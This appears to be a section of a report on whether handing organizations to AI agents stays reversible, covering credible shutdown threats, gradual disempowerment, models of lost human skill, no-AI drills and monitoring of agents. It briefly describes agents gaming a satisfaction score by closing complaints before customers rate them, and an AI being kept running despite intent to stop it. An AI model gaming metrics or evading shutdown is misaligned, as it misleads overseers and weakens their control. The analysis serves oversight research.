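A threat to halt an organization is credible only if the people making it would rather carry it out than back down. Suppose an AI-run company clears payments, and an outage would cost the public £40 million a day. The company's agents start overcharging customers by £10 million a day, and a replacement would take 30 days to install. If the regulator halts the company for those 30 days, customers avoid £300 million in charges but the public loses £1.2 billion. The company's owners therefore know that the regulator won't halt it.

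Now suppose trained people can run a reduced service, which lowers the cost of an outage to £5 million a day. Halting the company for 30 days would cost the public £150 million but avoid £300 million in charges, so the threat is credible. Having those people also lowers the damage the company can do before a halt is worthwhile from £40 million a day to £5 million.

The people in charge might also keep their authority but lose the ability to use it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in governments. An institution that relies on AI comes to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so it bypasses its experts. The experts leave or move to urgent work. The remaining staff are less able to question the AI's recommendations, which makes delegating more look sensible. Elections and budget votes continue,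 but officials mostly approve what the AI proposes.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Procedures that let people contest AI decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the assumptions of one author's model and are not measurements of any government. The mechanism is plausible even without the figures, because a board that cannot judge a recommendation has little choice but to accept it.

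#### Gradual disempowerment

Sahoo builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. On their account, economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI does the work, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to look after everyone's interests. Human labour therefore gives people influence, for example through the ability to strike, as well as providing a backup for AI.

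One answer is that people with reliable AI systems could use them to protect their own interests, for instance by having an AI check on a company or government. This would mainly help those who own or control such systems. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

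The operational standard also doesn't fully address Kulveit and colleagues' worry. If a bank keeps 100 people practised at running it in an emergency, its customers are better protected, but the 100 have little power to bargain on behalf of everyone whose labour the economy no longer needs. Keeping people influential in such an economy would take other measures, such as secure voting rights and a wide distribution of income.

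#### Seventy-two hours without AI

A 2026 proposal would require hospitals, chemical plants and other important institutions to show that they can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. They would record how long staff take to gain safe manual control, how many errors staff make, and what share of staff have taken part in a drill with the AI off.

Under the proposal, a chemical plant might aim for stable manual operation within 30 minutes. The plant would define in advance which warning signs require switching off the AI, and console operators could switch it off without waiting for specialists. Afterwards, the AI would at first only give advice, while people kept running the unit and compared that advice with their own decisions. The proposal's example is an imagined distillation column, so it provides no evidence of how well real plants would do.

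Three days is a sensible length for a first test because it covers several shift changes and some unplanned problems. But staff can get through three days by working overtime and postponing everything else, which they can't do for months. The insurer that needs four months to install a new provider would learn from a 72-hour drill only whether its staff could start the work, not whether they could continue for four months.

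### A model of lost skill

How much practice do people need to stay ready? Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of skills that people hand over to AI. *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people delegate:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D.$$

The first term is learning. It depends on how much people still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and on how much they already know. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. A second equation makes delegation grow when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds people's own, and when other people are delegating too:

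$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}.$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average share that people delegate, and γ and δ set how strongly they respond to better AI and to each other.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with AI at 50 levels of capability (*K*), and ran each simulation 50 times. With *K* below 0.80, people kept more than 80% of full capability. At 0.85 they kept 59%, at 0.90 they kept 16%, and at 0.95 they kept under 5%. The fall was steepest at about 0.85, and this threshold ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when they varied the assumptions. They call the result the enrichment paradox, because better AI leads to the collapse of the human skills that support it.

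The threshold comes from the equations, and nobody has observed it in a real workplace. Park and colleagues call it a "model-derived hypothesis". They divide AI scores on professional tests by expert human scores, which gives estimates of 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.94 to 0.96 for later models. If these ratios measured *K* in actual jobs, most professions would already be heading for collapse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios are upper bounds, because an AI that passes a bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job.

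The model's rates of forgetting are also uncertain. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose the rate that reproduces one reported decline. In education, that decline was a 17% lower score among students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed that experiment and found that the decline was not statistically reliable after accounting for the small number of classrooms. The students may still have learned less, but the experiment is weak evidence for a precise rate.

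#### Is the loss permanent?

Park and colleagues argue that people who have lost a skill almost completely can't recover it on any practical timescale, even without AI. They put the time at roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. This seems too pessimistic on their own equation. If people stop delegating, *D* is 0 and only the learning term remains. Learning starts slowly but speeds up as people regain skill. Solving the equation from *H* = 0 gives

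$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha}$$

for people to regain half of full capability, less than a twentieth of 100/α.

The number of years depends on the learning rate α, which Park and colleagues estimated from school mathematics scores in 15 countries. Those scores are a poor guide to how fast an adult can learn to decide insurance claims. The model also leaves out retired experts, written procedures and hiring from elsewhere. So it gives a reason to expect skills to fade, but not to think that an organization could never rebuild them.

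The simulations of compulsory practice are more useful. With *K* at 0.90, having people do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as a 92% increase, but people would still have lost more than two-thirds of full capability. Capability rose above one half only when people did 40% of their tasks without AI. An organization that followed the usual advice to "keep a hand in" might therefore keep much less skill than it expected.

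Those percentages refer to each person's own work. If people instead did 20% of all the work of an AI-run organization's 30,000 agents, the organization would need 25,200 people, assuming they worked as fast as the agents. A small team that does much of its own work unaided, like the 40 claims staff the insurer might keep, would be more practical.

### What the operational standard would rule out

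Many familiar services, including the domain name system, would fail the operational standard. People once connected telephone calls at switchboards, but no country could staff enough switchboards for today's calls. Most people wouldn't want fewer or slower calls so that human operators could take over, but they do want the telephone company to repair faults and obey the law, and to lose its licence if it doesn't.

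The standard would also cancel much of the benefit of automation. Suppose a company of 100 people used AI to do the work of 10,000. If it had to keep another 9,900 people trained and ready, it would save little on wages and might do better without AI. The standard would in effect ban AI from functions that people never performed, such as checking every bank transfer for fraud within a second.

A defender of the operational standard could reply that a telephone exchange follows fixed rules that engineers can inspect, while AI agents judge individual cases and their conduct can drift in ways nobody designed. Limiting the standard to work that requires judgement would allow the telephone network and the domain name system, but it would still rule out the fraud checks, because deciding whether a transfer looks suspicious takes judgement.

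The argument about credible threats is also less general than it appears. The regulator in the payment example could discipline the company without halting it, by keeping the agents running for 30 days while a second provider prepares to take over. The company would lose its business, although the delay would cost customers another £300 million. That threat is credible even if nobody can clear a payment by hand, provided a suitable second provider exists.

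Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that people may perform worse without a tool even if using it never damaged their skill. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet but may be as good as ever at accounting. A poor result in a 72-hour test without AI therefore doesn't prove that staff have lost skill. To find out, the organization would have to compare them with similar people who had used less AI. The poor result would still show that the organization couldn't rely on its staff in an emergency.

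### Whether the AI can still be replaced or redirected

Whether an AI-run organization meets the rival standard depends on other AI systems, on supervisors who understand the work, and on honest information about what the organization is doing.

#### Replacements with the same fault

Suppose two suppliers' systems each have a 10% chance of drifting. If their faults are independent, the chance that both drift is 1%. But if both are built on the same model, and that model has an 8% chance of a fault that makes both drift, the chance rises to slightly above 8%. With eight more suppliers using the same model, the chance that all ten drift would still be about 8%, because they would all share the fault. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure.

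Different company names are therefore little evidence that two systems make independent mistakes. A better check is to give both systems the same 1,000 cases with known answers. If each gets 100 wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be wrong on about 10 cases. If they are both wrong on 60, either they share a weakness or some of the cases are hard for everyone. Giving the same cases to people would help distinguish these explanations.

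People can also pick up the AI's faults. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. The trainees later repeated the bias when they made decisions without the AI, although they were slightly more accurate on some other cases. Standby staff who learned the work by watching the AI may therefore be a worse safeguard than one would expect from their number. They need some training on cases where experts established the right answer without the AI.

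#### Supervisors who understand the work

The power to change an organization's instructions is of limited use to someone who can't predict the result. Telling an insurer's AI agents to "be more generous with water damage" might make them pay fraudulent claims too. Someone has to know enough about claims to write a better rule and to notice if it goes wrong.

An organization's supervisors may see little of its activity. Anthropic reports that an online monitor checks every action on its internal platform, and that in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of these reach a person, and software handles the rest. According to Astera, reading all of Claude's output would take more than half the working week in some teams.

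Organizations also need junior staff who can become future supervisors. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that total technical hiring still grew, because the company had tripled in size in a year. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The study can't show how much of the fall in the junior share AI caused. Still, if many companies shift away from junior hires, in the 2030s they may run short of people with ten years' experience.

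Some evidence points the other way. Business Today reports that Anthropic's managers now contribute code twice as often as before, and a manager who works with agents directly may understand the system better than one who only reads summaries. Supervision could also improve if AI explains its work well, but people would need independent ways to check those explanations, so they would have to keep some knowledge of the work.

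#### Evidence and resistance

The people in charge of an AI-run organization will often learn about it from reports that its own agents write. These reports can mislead them without any AI intending it. For example, agents trying to raise a satisfaction score may start closing complaints before customers can rate them, and the score will rise as the service gets worse. A supervisor therefore has to check the reports against other sources, such as phone calls to customers or the bank's own records.

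People can also resist stopping an AI. The Pentagon staff who delayed removing Claude did so because they liked it. An AI-run organization would also have owners, suppliers and satisfied customers who could lobby or sue to keep it going, and it might have enough money to pay for their lawyers. Even people who intend to stop an AI can fail, as when OpenAI's automatic stop didn't end a training run.

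Operational capability helps with only some of this. Trained staff give the people in charge another source of judgement and make it easier to act on a suspicion. But they don't help if nobody notices the problem, as in the worked example. An outside auditor with direct access to the records may do more good than another 100 people on standby.

### Arrangements in between

An organization could keep people ready to provide only a minimum service. This is much cheaper than keeping enough staff to replace the whole organization, and it may be enough to make a halt credible. Someone has to choose the service before the emergency, since everyone will claim priority once it starts. The plan works best where urgent cases are easy to separate from the rest, as in a hospital, which can treat only emergencies for a day. It works badly where every part depends on every other, as in a connected electricity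 grid, because a company can't balance supply and demand for 2% of the grid while ignoring the other 98%.

A second AI provider can replace much more of the output than human staff can. To be a reliable replacement, it should already handle some of the live work, perhaps 10%, with its own copy of the records. A contract with an idle supplier costs less, but the organization would discover any problems only during a crisis. Even a provider that handles 10% well may lack the computing power for the other 90%, so the organization needs to test it at full volume.

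Rehearsed shutdowns test either arrangement. They also make people practise, and in Park and colleagues' simulations, regular AI failures left people more capable. With *K* at 0.90, capability was 0.13 when the AI never failed and 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. No payment company could accept that many interruptions. One 72-hour drill a year would take up less than 1% of the time but give people little practice, so it is better suited to testing whether they are ready than to training them.

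Another possibility is to reserve certain decisions for people, as Sahoo proposes for high-impact choices in government. For example, people would decide whose benefits an agency may cut off, while AI processed the payments. Sahoo accepts that this would be slower in order to keep people able to govern. It would preserve human judgement about aims, but the officials would still be unable to make the payments themselves.

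Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use the phrase "governable dependence" in discussing people's reliance on AI, and their framework doesn't prescribe independence from it. The phrase could also describe an organization that can't do without AI but whose owners and regulators can still inspect it, change it and move its work elsewhere. That is a reasonable aim for functions beyond human scale, but it needs tests as definite as the 72-hour one, because almost any organization could call its own dependence governable. One such test would be to move all the work to another provider for a week and have outsiders count the errors.

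### Three invented organizations

A marketing firm, a payment clearer and a military supply command have each handed nearly all their work to AI agents. All the figures are invented. The last row assumes that a person can make 10 adverts, check 240 payments or decide on 30 supply orders a day.

| | Marketing firm | Payment clearer | Military supply command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | 40,000 personalised adverts | 40 million payments between banks | 600,000 orders for supplies |
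| Human staff | 6 | 150 | 300 |
| Tolerable outage | Three weeks | Four hours | Two days for fuel, ammunition and medical supplies |
| People needed to do all the work | 4,000 | About 167,000 | 20,000 |

#### The marketing firm

Under the operational definition, the marketing firm's handover is irreversible, because six people can't make 40,000 adverts a day. Its clients have little reason to care, since they can wait three weeks and most could find another agency in that time. Under the rival definition, the handover is reversible, even if every other agency also uses AI.

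Shutdown capability is the ability that matters here, because the agents buy advertising space with clients' money, and a faulty campaign could spend a year's budget overnight or make false claims about a medicine. Stopping the agents isn't enough if the adverts they have already booked keep running.

The directors could test this by ordering a halt without warning and checking the advertising platforms' own records an hour later. If new adverts were still appearing, or money was still leaving clients' accounts, the firm would have lost its shutdown capability. It would be just as worrying if the directors had to ask the agents which accounts to close.

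#### The payment clearer

The payment clearer can't stop for long, and no country could find 167,000 people to replace it by the afternoon. It most needs the ability to rebuild within four hours. A second provider could process the same payments every day and compare its totals with the first provider's, so it would always be ready to take over.

A small human service would still be useful. If 20,000 payments a day were urgent, such as hospital wages, 84 people could check them by hand, and the clearer already has 150 staff. But those payments are only 0.05% of the total. Under the operational definition, the handover would count as reversible only if the regulator had accepted that level of service, which is hard to believe for an outage of more than a day or two. Under the other definition, the second provider makes the handover reversible if that provider is truly independent.

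The clearer would have lost its ability to rebuild if the two providers kept making the same mistakes on test payments, or if the second provider needed the first one's agents to explain the records. Another sign would be that the regulator kept postponing the yearly switch because the banks feared disruption. People who are too worried to try a planned switch on a quiet Sunday are unlikely to order one in a crisis.

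#### The military supply command

A second AI provider is less help to the supply command, because an enemy may attack the networks and data centres that both providers use. The enemy would also time its attack for when an outage does the most damage. In peacetime the command might be able to reverse the handover by switching to another AI, but it can't count on that in a war.

The command therefore needs operational capability for its most important supplies. If these account for 3,000 orders a day, 100 officers could handle them, and 300 could cover three shifts. The command meets the operational definition if the armed forces can accept that level of service. The officers would have to maintain it until the networks worked again, perhaps for months, so passing a 72-hour test would not be enough.

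There is also a political reason to keep those officers. A commander who wants to cut off fuel to units that refuse an unlawful order now needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Their ability to refuse is an example of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose when institutions no longer need them. If agents run the depots, a few people with the right passwords might be enough to cut off the fuel. Officers who can release fuel without the AI's approval would preserve some of that influence.

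A drill with the networks off would show that the command had lost its operational capability if its officers couldn't find out what each depot held, or if base commanders ignored the officers' orders and waited for the AI to come back. Whether the officers can redirect the trucks needs a separate test, such as moving priority from one region to another and having someone at the depots count the trucks. If the screens at headquarters show the new priority but the trucks still go to the old region, the officers no longer control the trucks, even though they still have formal authority over them.
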